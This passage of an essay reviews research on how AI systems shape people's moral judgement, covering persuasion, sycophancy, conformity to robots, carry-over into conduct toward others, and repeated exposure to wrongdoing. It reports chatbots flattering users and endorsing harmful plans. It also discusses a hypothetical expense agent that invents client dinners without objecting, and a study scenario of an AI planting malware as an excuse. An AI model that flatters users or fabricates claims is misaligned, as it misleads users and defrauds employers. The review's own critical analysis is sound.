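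Even if the shift lasted, it was narrow. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and when the chatbot argued for leniency, these ratings fell only from 6.52 to 6.35 and then 6.23, a drop that could be due to chance. When it argued for strictness, they rose, but the rise was significant only at the two-week rating. So participants whom the chatbot persuaded to judge the manager less harshly didn't clearly want him punished less. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. Participants also rated the same eight acts each time, so someone who came to judge this manager less harshly may still judge other nepotism as harshly as before.

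Participants found the persuasive and the chatty versions equally likable and convincing. The researchers believe this shows that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like them. The finding that the same chatbot could make people stricter is at least as important as the finding about leniency. It suggests that the direction of the argument matters more than the fact that a machine is making it.

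### Chatbots that excuse what the user has done

People often consult a chatbot after they have behaved badly. Developers have trained many chatbots on users' approval, and users like to hear that they were right. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the largest experiments on how sycophancy affects people.

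In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done. In the third, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or challenged them. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got flattering replies and those who got critical ones.

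| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, though the letters were only an exploratory measure.

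Neither a warm tone nor a label saying who had written the reply significantly changed these judgements. People who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more and rated it more highly than people who thought an AI had written the same words, but the flattery affected both groups about equally. As in the dice experiment by Leib and colleagues, knowing that the advice came from a machine did not reduce its influence. People also preferred the flattering chatbot, and those who used it said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to it than those who used the critical one.

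Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by leaving out the other person in the conflict. The flattering replies were much less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. In Bandura's terms, this would help the user play down the harm. If the employee asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to blame a colleague for her late report, and it talks only about the stress she was under, she can more easily forget about the colleague.

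The experiments had no neutral group, so they don't show that flattery made anyone worse than they would have been without a chatbot. The gap could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were at fault. Some may have been right not to apologize, and a critical chatbot may have persuaded them to do so. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because a crowd had already judged who was at fault, but the participants had no friendship to lose.

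The researchers also measured how often chatbots flatter people. They gave 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the cases where they took a side. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so the models could differ from the community only by siding with the writer. The models also endorsed 47 percent of statements about plainly harmful plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, and this result is harder to dismiss. The models are now old, and newer ones may flatter less.

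Like the dice experiments, these experiments each lasted only one session, so they don't show whether people's standards fall over prolonged interaction. The researchers didn't test, for example, whether people who were told they were right about one quarrel were slower to apologise in the next.

### Following a machine's example

A role model can sway people without recommending or excusing anything. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but people went along with the actors about a third of the time.

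Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the actors with three small humanoid robots. Of 60 adults, 20 judged the lines alone, 20 sat with three human actors and 20 sat with the robots. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors or robots all gave the same wrong answer. Adults who sat with the actors made more mistakes on those rounds than adults who were alone, and 83 percent of their mistakes matched the actors' answer. Adults who sat with the robots did as well as those who were alone. The groups were small, but the results make it unlikely that the robots had an effect nearly as large as the human actors did.

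Children aged seven to nine behaved differently. The 22 who sat with the robots did worse on the 12 rounds than the 21 who worked alone, and 74 percent of their wrong answers matched the robots'. They did no worse on the other rounds, so the robots hadn't just distracted them. The researchers didn't test children with human actors, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly, so we don't know whether children follow robots as readily as they follow other children. They may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into their school.

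Adults can tell which line is longer without a robot's help. Moral questions are rarely that clear, and people may give more weight to an example when they are unsure. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) tested this in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, using vignettes about mildly bad behaviour, such as a woman getting a job because her father is close to the boss. Participants first decided in private whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, they answered again in front of three actors, who always said the opposite of what the participant had first said. The participants changed 43 percent of their judgements.

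In a second study, 138 participants joined a group in virtual reality and were told that either people or an AI controlled the other characters. They conformed 28 percent of the time, with no detectable difference between those told it was people and those told it was an AI. Adults had ignored the robots, but the virtual characters may have felt more like company than small plastic robots did. The percentages probably overstate conformity. Everyone in the first study faced a group that disagreed with them, but the cases were deliberately borderline and had only two possible answers, so some people would have switched after two weeks without any pressure. People may also have gone along in public while keeping their own opinion, as Asch's participants often did.

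Language models can also give reasons for their answers. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people answered moral dilemmas in three conditions: facing a human majority, seeing brief answers from an AI, and seeing an AI's answers with explanations. The AI that explained its answers influenced people's answers about as much as the human majority did, though apparently by a different mechanism. Because a machine that explains its choices is close to being an adviser, this result is better evidence about how arguments influence people than about how examples do.

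Several machines don't necessarily influence people more than one does. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tests advice from multiple AIs, also reviews earlier work on conformity to machines and describes the evidence as mixed. People are less likely to conform to fit in with robots than with other people, though the tendency is stronger when the robots look or act human. In one line of research, groups of chatbot characters that shared a participant's identity made people more willing to donate. However, one study found that users didn't treat agreement among several AIs as a sign that the answer was more reliable, apparently because they saw the AIs as search tools. If the employee thinks of her expense agent that way, she is unlikely to take its habits as evidence of what decent people do.

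### An agent that never argues

The expense agent asks what to pad without saying that padding is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, came close to testing the effect of such a question. They showed 58 people a video of a laboratory where a computer was running an overnight experiment, and asked how permissible it would be for a robot in the lab to knock over one of the computers. Nearly everyone thought it was wrong. In the next video, half of the participants saw a man tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw him ask the robot to inspect a computer, and the robot asked the same question.

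After seeing the robot ask which computer to knock over, people rated knocking one over as more permissible than they had before. Their ratings rose about one standard deviation more than the other group's, a large effect. The robot never recommended anything or touched a computer. It only failed to object, because its designers had built it to resolve an ambiguous command before checking whether the command was wrong.

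Jackson and Williams concede that the man's request may have caused the change. A viewer who sees a lab member calmly order a robot to destroy a computer might conclude that the computer is broken or unneeded. Hearing the idea repeatedly could also have made it seem less shocking. To isolate the robot's effect, an experimenter would have to keep the man's request the same and vary only the reply, with one robot asking which computer he means and another refusing. The participants also judged what the robot may do in that room, a minute after the video, and may have been as strict as before about their own behavior.

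Still, the study suggests that an agent could influence people without trying to, because people may take silence as approval when a listener could have objected but didn't. When Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply in their experiments, they found that people often read it as taking their side. The employee may likewise see approval when her agent accepts an invented dinner and asks only for the date.

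What she learns from the agent's silence depends on whom she attributes it to. If the company supplied the agent, she may conclude that the finance department tolerates some padding. She would then have changed her mind about the company's rules, perhaps correctly, while her own standard stayed the same. Her manager could test this by telling her that the agent can't recognise a false claim. If padding then seems as wrong to her as it did in January, she had only misunderstood the software. If it still seems fine, more has changed than her understanding of the software.

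The flattery experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether the gap that Cheng and colleagues found came mostly from praise or from criticism. This also matters for amoral agents, which neither praise nor criticise an employee. If most of the gap came from praise, a silent agent should do her little harm. If most of it came from criticism, people depend on others to tell them when they are wrong, and a company that replaces a blunt assistant with a silent agent removes that check. The answer may differ between someone who is already ashamed and someone who hasn't noticed a problem.

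People are probably also more likely to take silence as approval from some machines than from others. A paper form accepts any figure, so nobody thinks it has approved a false one. But when an agent processing an expense claim queries a missing receipt and corrects the exchange rate, yet accepts an invented dinner, it seems to have checked the dinner and found nothing wrong. If people do reason this way, amoral agents will influence their users more as their other abilities improve.

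## Carry-over from machines to other people

Carry-over is a change that a machine causes in how someone later treats or judges other people. It would be much better evidence of lowered moral standards than padding claims through an agent, lying to a booking system or swearing at a chatbot. Someone may do these things only because machines make them easy, and still treat her colleagues as she did before.

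Carry-over means that interacting with machines changes how a person treats other people. Someone who becomes ruder to every chatbot but not to people doesn't show carry-over, and neither does someone who insults chatbots but was already insulting waiters before using them.

Researchers often use "moral spillover" more broadly. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) applies it to any transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another, including from one machine to the next. For example, in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), people read about an AI that deliberately put malicious software on its company's equipment as an excuse for falling behind. They then thought worse of AIs in general, but reading about a human who did the same didn't lower people's opinion of humans in general. This finding is about how people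 judge machines, so it doesn't bear on whether people hold each other to a lower standard.

Much of the uncertainty about carry-over comes from whom researchers compared the machine's users with.

### After unfair treatment by an AI

An amoral system can also treat the employee unfairly, for example if scheduling software gives her every weekend shift in December. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such treatment makes people less willing to act against a wrongdoer later. In the first game, each participant got an unfair share of money or work from either an AI or a person, and could only accept it. In the second game, the participant divided the money, and could give up some of it to punish a different person who had behaved unfairly. The four experiments had 2,425 participants in total.

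| Experiment | People | Punished, after an unfair AI | Punished, after an unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 78% | 88% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74% | 84% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

These gaps are all unlikely to be due to chance, and the last is by far the clearest. In that experiment, the first game involved dividing time instead of money, and choices in the second game had real consequences. The rates probably jumped after the first experiment because the researchers added a fair player to the second game. Some participants may then have chosen to punish mainly to side with that player.

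Participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same unfair share, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this weakened participants' desire to punish injustice. In an article for The Conversation, three of the researchers, Cian, Longoni and Kyung, call the result a kind of desensitisation. They suggest that after an AI assigns someone an unfair shift, that person may be less likely to report a co-worker's misconduct.

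But the experiments compared an unfair AI only with an unfair person. No group got a fair share in the first game or skipped it, so we don't know how many people would have punished the wrongdoer anyway. If that figure is 77 percent for the last experiment, the AI's unfairness made people less likely to punish, by 13 percentage points. If it is 64 percent, the AI's unfairness had no effect, and unfair treatment by a person made people more likely to punish. If it is 70 percent, the AI's unfairness made people less likely to punish and the person's made them more likely to.

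The findings about blame make it more likely that the unfair person, not the AI, caused most of the difference between the groups. Someone who has just been cheated by a person is angry and can take it out on another player in the second game. Someone who blames nobody for her bad luck should be in roughly the same mood as when she arrived. If so, "desensitisation" is the wrong word, because the people who dealt with the AI were as sensitive to unfairness as anyone else.

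The result could still matter to a company. If software takes over the unfair decisions that managers used to make, fewer employees will be angry enough to report a fake hotel bill, though their standards would be no lower than those of people who had not been treated unfairly.

### After playing with a selfish bot

Harrell and Traeger (2025) point out in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* that Zhang and colleagues had no neutral or kind AI for comparison. Their own two experiments had one, but measured cooperation instead of punishment. Each of 4,171 American adults played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, then ten more with a different partner, who was a real person. The researchers told some participants that the first partner was a bot and others that it was another participant.

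In fact, the first partner was always a program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or played tit for tat (cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move). Harrell and Traeger could therefore separate the effect of a partner's selfishness from the effect of thinking the partner was a machine.

Selfishness carried over from the first game to the second. People whose first partner had always defected began the second game much like people whose first partner had chosen at random, but by the third or fourth round they were cooperating less, and they didn't recover. People who had met a cooperative or tit-for-tat partner cooperated more at first, but in the second experiment this difference had disappeared by about the fifth round. Whether people thought the first partner was a bot or a human made no detectable difference to these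 effects.

Of the carry-over experiments described here, this one comes closest to comparing an amoral machine with a scrupulous one. The amoral machine made people treat others worse, but a selfish person had about the same effect, so the effect seems to depend on the partner's behavior rather than on whether the partner is a machine or a person.

But the bot may have changed what people expected of others more than what they thought was right. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect just to protect herself. Someone who starts out cooperating with a stranger and stops after three rounds seems to have learned to avoid being exploited. The trust game would be a better test, because its second player can't be protecting herself if she keeps all the money.

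Good behaviour by machines may carry over too. Manoli and Pauketat describe an experiment by Peter, Kühne and Barco in which participants who had interacted with a kind and helpful robot gave more to other people than those who had interacted with a less helpful one. In another study, people donated more to charity after a robot hugged them.

#### Does it matter that the partner was a machine?

Harrell and Traeger also found that people who had first played with a bot cooperated less with the next person, whatever the bot's strategy. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating in a given round were 0.74 times those of people who thought they had first played with a human. For example, a 60 percent chance of cooperating would fall to about 53 percent.

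The effect was much larger in the first experiment, with a ratio of 0.48, but that experiment had two problems. The researchers paired people who came from the same condition, so two wary players could make each other warier. People who had played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real. In the second experiment the researchers paired people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

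The researchers adjusted their figures for how much each person had cooperated in the first game, which they treat as a baseline. The first partner had already influenced that cooperation, so it isn't a true baseline. If anything, the adjustment probably makes the effects look too small, because someone who cooperates with a bot as often as other people cooperate with a human is probably unusually cooperative.

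Even before the first round, people felt less empathy for a bot than for a supposed human, and this seemed to explain part of the gap. When the researchers adjusted for empathy, the ratio in the second experiment rose from 0.74 to 0.82. They suggest that people who have dealt with a bot carry their reduced empathy into the next encounter. Kant made a similar but stronger claim that cruelty to animals hardens people towards each other, though these games involved no cruelty.

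It also counts against the idea that people keep their treatment of machines entirely separate from their treatment of humans. If the players had merely not applied their moral standards to the bot, as video-game players don't to a shopkeeper in the game, they should have treated the next real person as well as everybody else did.

Harrell and Traeger describe the bots as reducing cooperation, but their data fit a less worrying explanation equally well. Ten rounds with a supposed human may have made people more cooperative, while ten rounds with a bot may have had no effect. No group went straight to the second game, so there is no baseline to show which explanation is right. The experiments on punishment have the same gap. The missing baseline doesn't affect the comparison between selfish and cooperative bots.

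### Machines that seem to have feelings

The bots in those games appeared only as a picture of a robot on a screen. Harrell and Traeger expect that more humanlike machines might arouse more empathy and so do less damage to cooperation. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found nearly the opposite. They argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as closer to human, though still below humans. People then see the two categories as more alike, so other people start to seem slightly more like machines.

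In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. Everyone then read about three ways to treat workers: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking all their movements with a wristband. Support was low in both groups, averaging 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 7 among people who had seen the dancing and 2.64 among those who had seen the parkour.

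A second experiment, with 451 people, measured dehumanisation directly. Participants rated how far people in general lacked human qualities, for instance by being "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The dancing robot again had the worse effect, with an average dehumanisation rating of 3.32, compared with 2.99 for the parkour robot. But when a description added that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision, the result reversed, with averages of 2.83 for the dancing robot and 3.16 for the parkour robot.

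Kim and McGill explain the reversal as a contrast effect, in which a robot with X-ray vision seems too strange to group with humans and so makes ordinary people look more human by comparison. The reversal also weakens a rival explanation, that impressive machines make people seem inferior and therefore less worthy of good treatment. If that were the cause, a superhuman robot should have made matters worse.

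A third experiment, with 651 people, tested whether an AI's intelligence alone has the same effect. Participants read about an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions, an AI that makes medical diagnoses, or a program that summarises survey answers. Only the therapist raised dehumanisation, to 3.12, compared with 2.92 for the diagnostic system and 2.86 for the survey program.

#### A gift card and a donation

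Two further experiments gave participants something to gain or lose. In one, 280 people read an article describing AI as either very good or rather bad at understanding emotions. They then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between a $25 Amazon gift card and a $25 Costco gift card, which they would receive if they won a draw. Among those who had read that AI was very good at understanding emotions, 65 percent chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the others.

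In the other, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service. One version adapted its tone to a customer's mood, while the other wrote a summary so that customers wouldn't have to repeat themselves. Participants could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of the company's human staff. Of those who read about the assistant that adapted its tone, 37 percent donated, compared with 50 percent of those who read about the other version.

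Each result has another possible explanation. An enthusiastic article about AI could make a technology company more attractive, whatever readers think of its workers. If an assistant can soothe angry customers, the human staff may seem to need less help. Choosing Amazon is also weak evidence of callousness. Kim and McGill's *Methodological Details Appendix* reports a preliminary test in which 80 percent of 40 people chose the Amazon card after reading a similar article. The argument depends on several imperfect measures giving results in the same direction.

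The appendix also describes an experiment with a no-AI comparison group, which most of this research lacks. In it, 844 people read about a furniture website and said how many of 5,000 bonus points, worth about $50, they would give to a housing charity. They pledged 1,318 points on average when the site had an AI designer with a friendly mascot and a conversational style, and 1,716 when the AI was plain and menu-driven. For sites without AI, the averages were 1,641 with the mascot and 1,401 without it. Across the two styles, the average pledge was about 1,517 points with AI and 1,521 without, so reading about an AI didn't in itself make people less generous.

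These machines differed in how much they seemed to feel, and none of them did anything wrong, so the results bear on amoral agents only indirectly. If Kim and McGill are right, an agent that invents client dinners but seems to feel nothing should do no harm of this particular kind, while a warm chatbot that refuses to lie might do some. A company that tried to discourage cheating by making its expense agent sound hurt could make its staff slightly less considerate towards each other. It is unknown how long this effect would last, since Kim and McGill claim only that brief exposure changes people "at least transiently".

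### People who became stricter after training an AI

Contact with a machine can also make people less tolerant of unfairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments in which people played the ultimatum game and decided whether to accept other players' offers. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make its own offers. These people changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair, even when they couldn't benefit from the training. The change persisted in a later session, after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI.

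*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes an early version. In the first experiment, 213 people each received 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other participants. A webcam icon reminded the training group that an AI was learning from them. The training group turned down offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group did, but treated fair offers no differently. Participants responded to human and AI partners in much the same way, so the training group was stricter with people as well as with machines.

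Participants in this experiment lost little money by being strict. Their bonus was 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Refusing $3 therefore carried a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, or a little over half a cent on average.

The researchers interpret the later behaviour as a habit. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news report from their university, says that they didn't ask participants about their motives. In the report, Kool says people may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical, and could have been "taking the easy way out". A returning participant might refuse a $2 offer because she remembers refusing one last time, without thinking further about fairness. Refusing an unfair offer also defends her own interests, so it doesn't show that she would object if somebody else were cheated.

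Even so, this is the only one of these experiments on economic choices to find a change that lasted into another session, and the participants had become stricter. The reason may be that they were teaching the AI, which made them partly responsible for what it later did. The employee who lets her agent invent a dinner is instead handing responsibility away. If this explanation is right, she should become stricter in a job where she corrects the agent's false claims, and possibly laxer in one where she only approves them, even if the software is the same.

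### Weeks of contact instead of minutes

The longer trials concern companion chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

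People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. That fits Kim and McGill's view that a machine has to seem humanlike before it changes how people see each other. But a greater impact on Guingrich and Graziano's measure is not necessarily a harmful one. People who think of a chatbot as a person may also be quicker to credit it with influence.

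*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants used ChatGPT by voice or text for at least five minutes a day on assigned tasks. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less with real people. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, and loneliness may have led some of them to use it more.

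A study of the chatbot Replika covers a longer period but did not randomly assign participants. Researchers compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned Replika. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a report from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto University says that the chatbot makes human relationships seem more demanding and that "over time, people stop reaching out".

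These three studies are about company and loneliness, and people can see their friends less often without becoming less honest with them. Withdrawal might still weaken moral standards indirectly, because friends are among the people who point out bad behavior, but none of the studies tested this.

The table compares the experiments and trials by the features a decisive test would need. In every study, the researchers assigned people to conditions at random.

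| Study | Contact with the machine | Badly behaved machine compared with a well-behaved one? | Outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One unfair decision | No | Paying to punish a wrongdoer | In the next game |
| Harrell and Traeger | Ten rounds, in a study of 10 to 13 minutes | Yes | Cooperation with a stranger | In the next game |
| Kim and McGill | A short video or text | No | Views of people, treatment of workers, donations | In the same survey |
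| Treiman and colleagues | 24 rounds, about six minutes (2023 version) | No | Refusing unfair offers | Also in a later session (2024) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | No | Social health and relationships | Over the three weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | No | Loneliness and socialising | Over the four weeks |

The experiments that measured moral conduct towards people lasted minutes, and none of the weeks-long trials measured it. A trial lasting weeks could easily do so by assigning people to a companion chatbot that either goes along with insults or objects to them, and testing their conduct towards other people before and afterwards.

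Some claims about longer-term effects are still theoretical. Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, describes a paper by Ozturkcan and colleagues on what they call "robotoid humanness". They propose that people who often deal with customer-service AI will gradually lose their quirks and adopt the style of communication that the software handles best. The paper includes no tests on people. It is also more about how people talk and see themselves than how they treat each other, and a customer who learns to speak in short, predictable sentences could still be kind.

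### Children and voice assistants

A child can usually get a voice assistant to play a song by shouting an order without saying please, and parents may reasonably wonder whether she will start speaking to people that way. Children could be more susceptible than adults, since in the line-judging experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, seven- to nine-year-olds followed the robots' wrong answers but adults didn't.

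Manoli and Pauketat describe a 2016 study in which five- and seven-year-olds who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. This transfer is from animals to machines, while the parents' question is about transfer from machines to people. The families had also chosen whether to keep a dog, so those with dogs may have differed from the others in other ways.

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington, tested whether children would carry a word over from a machine to people. A talking agent taught 22 children, aged five to ten, to say "bungo" when it spoke too slowly. The children were selective about using the word with people. Most later tried it on their parents, often as a joke, but few used it with a researcher who spoke slowly.

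A child who finds it funny to talk to a parent like a robot has to know that parents and robots are different, which is mildly reassuring. But the children had only just learned "bungo", and the word is odd enough for them to notice themselves saying it. Leaving out "please" is much harder to notice, especially for a child who has been doing it every day for years.

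## What repeated exposure to wrongdoing does to judgement

The employee may watch her expense agent pad hundreds of claims over eight months, whereas most experiments on amoral machines last a few minutes. Psychologists have studied longer and repeated exposure, but mainly to wrongdoing by people and companies, so their results are only indirect evidence about machines.

Repeated exposure could affect her judgement in several ways, and not always in the same direction. An invented dinner may bother her less the tenth time she sees one. If she has profited from small lies, she may find larger ones easier. What she counts as padding may also change with how much of it she sees.

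### The tenth invented dinner

The moral repetition effect is the finding that a wrongdoing seems less unethical after someone has encountered it several times. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people and 73,265 observations. Participants rated acts such as sharing fake news, business misconduct and everyday misdeeds as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read an identical description.

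Effron suggests that repeated wrongdoing seems less wrong because people judge acts partly by how they feel about them. A reader who learns that a flight attendant slapped a crying baby gets angry. On a second reading she is less angry, so the slap seems a little less wrong. In the experiments, repetition weakened people's negative feelings, and weaker feelings went with milder judgements. Better evidence is that the effect disappeared when participants were told to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion. A rival explanation, that repeated acts seem more common and therefore more acceptable, got only mixed support.

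If this is right, the employee hasn't necessarily changed her principles. She may still recognize that inventing a dinner is fraud when she thinks about it, but no longer get angry enough to do so.

In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested the effect of repetition outside the laboratory. For 15 days they texted 607 Americans five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a company whose headphones had exploded in a man's ear. Each person received eight invented headlines between one and 15 times. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the acts in those eight headlines and eight new ones were, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The familiar wrongdoings averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. Weaker anger statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap, and a sense that the acts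 were less unusual accounted for a smaller part. Repetition also made the invented stories seem truer.

The exposure lasted two weeks, but the change in judgement may not last that long. Five of the eight repeated headlines had last arrived the day before the survey, so this experiment couldn't have shown whether people's anger recovers after a month without reminders.

The first few repetitions mattered most. In Pillai and colleagues' model, a headline's rating fell by about 0.55 points each time the number of times people had seen it doubled. If that pattern continued, seeing the same wrongdoing every working day for eight months, or about 170 times, would lower its rating from 81 to about 77. This is guesswork, because nobody in the experiment saw a headline more than 16 times, but it suggests that long exposure to one kind of wrongdoing wouldn't by itself make people think it acceptable.

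### How many people it takes to detect the effect

Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, propose that hearing about a scandal from many sources has two opposing effects. Repetition dulls people's feelings, but it also shows them that many others are paying attention and disapprove. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but no longer made their judgements milder.

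Without that reminder, repetition usually made people's judgements more lenient. In an experiment described in Brady and Effron's online supplement, 1,003 British participants saw headlines about corporate wrongdoing, with each repeat coming from a different news outlet. On a 100-point scale where higher scores were harsher, they gave wrongdoings they had read about before an average of 68.65, and new ones 70.52. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11, which implies that the within-person differences had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 54 people in 100 rated the familiar wrongdoings more leniently than the new ones and 46 rated them more harshly, compared with an even split if repetition had no effect.

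A study needs many participants to tell 54 from 50. For a comparison within persons, the number required is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

where d is the standardised difference. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided significance test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With d = 0.11, this gives (2.80 / 0.11)² = 648, so about 650 people.

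Published sample-size calculations give similar results. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, planned for larger effects and used statistical software to calculate that they needed 50 people to detect a difference of 0.40 and 66 to detect 0.35. The formula gives 49 and 64. Pillai and colleagues estimated by simulation that 607 participants gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points, which is about the size of the difference they found. An experiment with 40 or 50 people would usually miss an effect this small, and if it found one, it would probably overestimate its size.

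Comparing an amoral agent with a scrupulous one would take far more people, because each person would use only one of them, so differences in how strict people are would no longer cancel out. If ratings varied as much as they did in the British experiment, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group to detect the same 1.87 points.

### Milder about one act, or about wrongdoing in general?

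All of these experiments compare wrongdoings that a person has seen before with wrongdoings that are new to her. They can therefore detect extra leniency towards the acts that people had already read about, but not a general fall in moral standards. If two weeks of scandals had made participants more lenient about everything, they would have judged the new headlines less harshly too, and the comparison would not have shown the change.

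So the moral repetition effect is evidence that the employee may become less bothered by invented dinners than by other frauds, but not that she will also become less bothered by forged signatures. To test that, researchers would need to send a comparison group equally frequent messages about something harmless, such as the weather, and then ask both groups about wrongdoings that neither had seen. Pillai and colleagues had no such group, and even their filler headlines described corporate misconduct.

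### When one's own lies grow

Participants in the repetition experiments only read about wrongdoing. The employee who asks for a padded claim also does wrong herself, and her small lies may make larger ones easier. The proposed cause is that the discomfort of lying fades with practice, much as anger fades, and her restraint weakens with it.

*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) describes an earlier brain-imaging experiment in which participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. Their lies grew with repeated opportunities to cheat, but only when they themselves stood to gain. As the lies grew, dishonesty produced a weaker response in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. This is consistent with fading discomfort but doesn't prove it, because the amygdala responds to much besides guilt.

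Reeck and Ariely tested whether some people end up cheating all the time. In their first experiment, 36 students saw 100 patterns of dots for one second each and said which side of a line had more dots. Answering "right" paid 5 cents and answering "left" paid half a cent, whether or not the answer was correct. The students wrongly answered "right" on 9 percent of the patterns with more dots on the left in an unpaid practice round, and on 51 percent when they were paid. By the end, 19 of the 36 were giving the better-paying answer every time. They also answered faster than before, which the researchers take as a sign that they had stopped weighing the decision.

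Some of these 19 may not have changed at all. Students counted as constant cheaters if they gave the better-paying answer on all of the last tenth of the patterns where it was false, which is only about five patterns. Someone who lied on 80 percent of such patterns throughout would lie on all of the last five about a third of the time. One student's unbroken run began on the third pattern, too early for a gradual slide. People also tend to speed up at any task with practice.

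Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis of earlier data, which is more relevant to the employee, found that people were more likely to end up cheating constantly when the temptation grew gradually than when it changed abruptly. An agent that rounds up a taxi fare in January, invents a ride in April and adds a client dinner in September would expose her to a similarly gradual increase in temptation.

Ariely also co-wrote the brain-imaging study, so the two papers aren't independent. Reis and colleagues did not find the same escalation in lying. They had 40 people roll a die 90 times while memorising strings of letters, and the average report was 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second. If anything, people lied less as they went on. In a second experiment, with 46 people and 180 rolls, reports didn't change significantly from block to block. Lying also didn't increase when the researchers paid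 participants for one randomly chosen trial, as the brain-imaging study had done. The samples were too small to rule out a modest rise, and the memory task may have interfered with lying.

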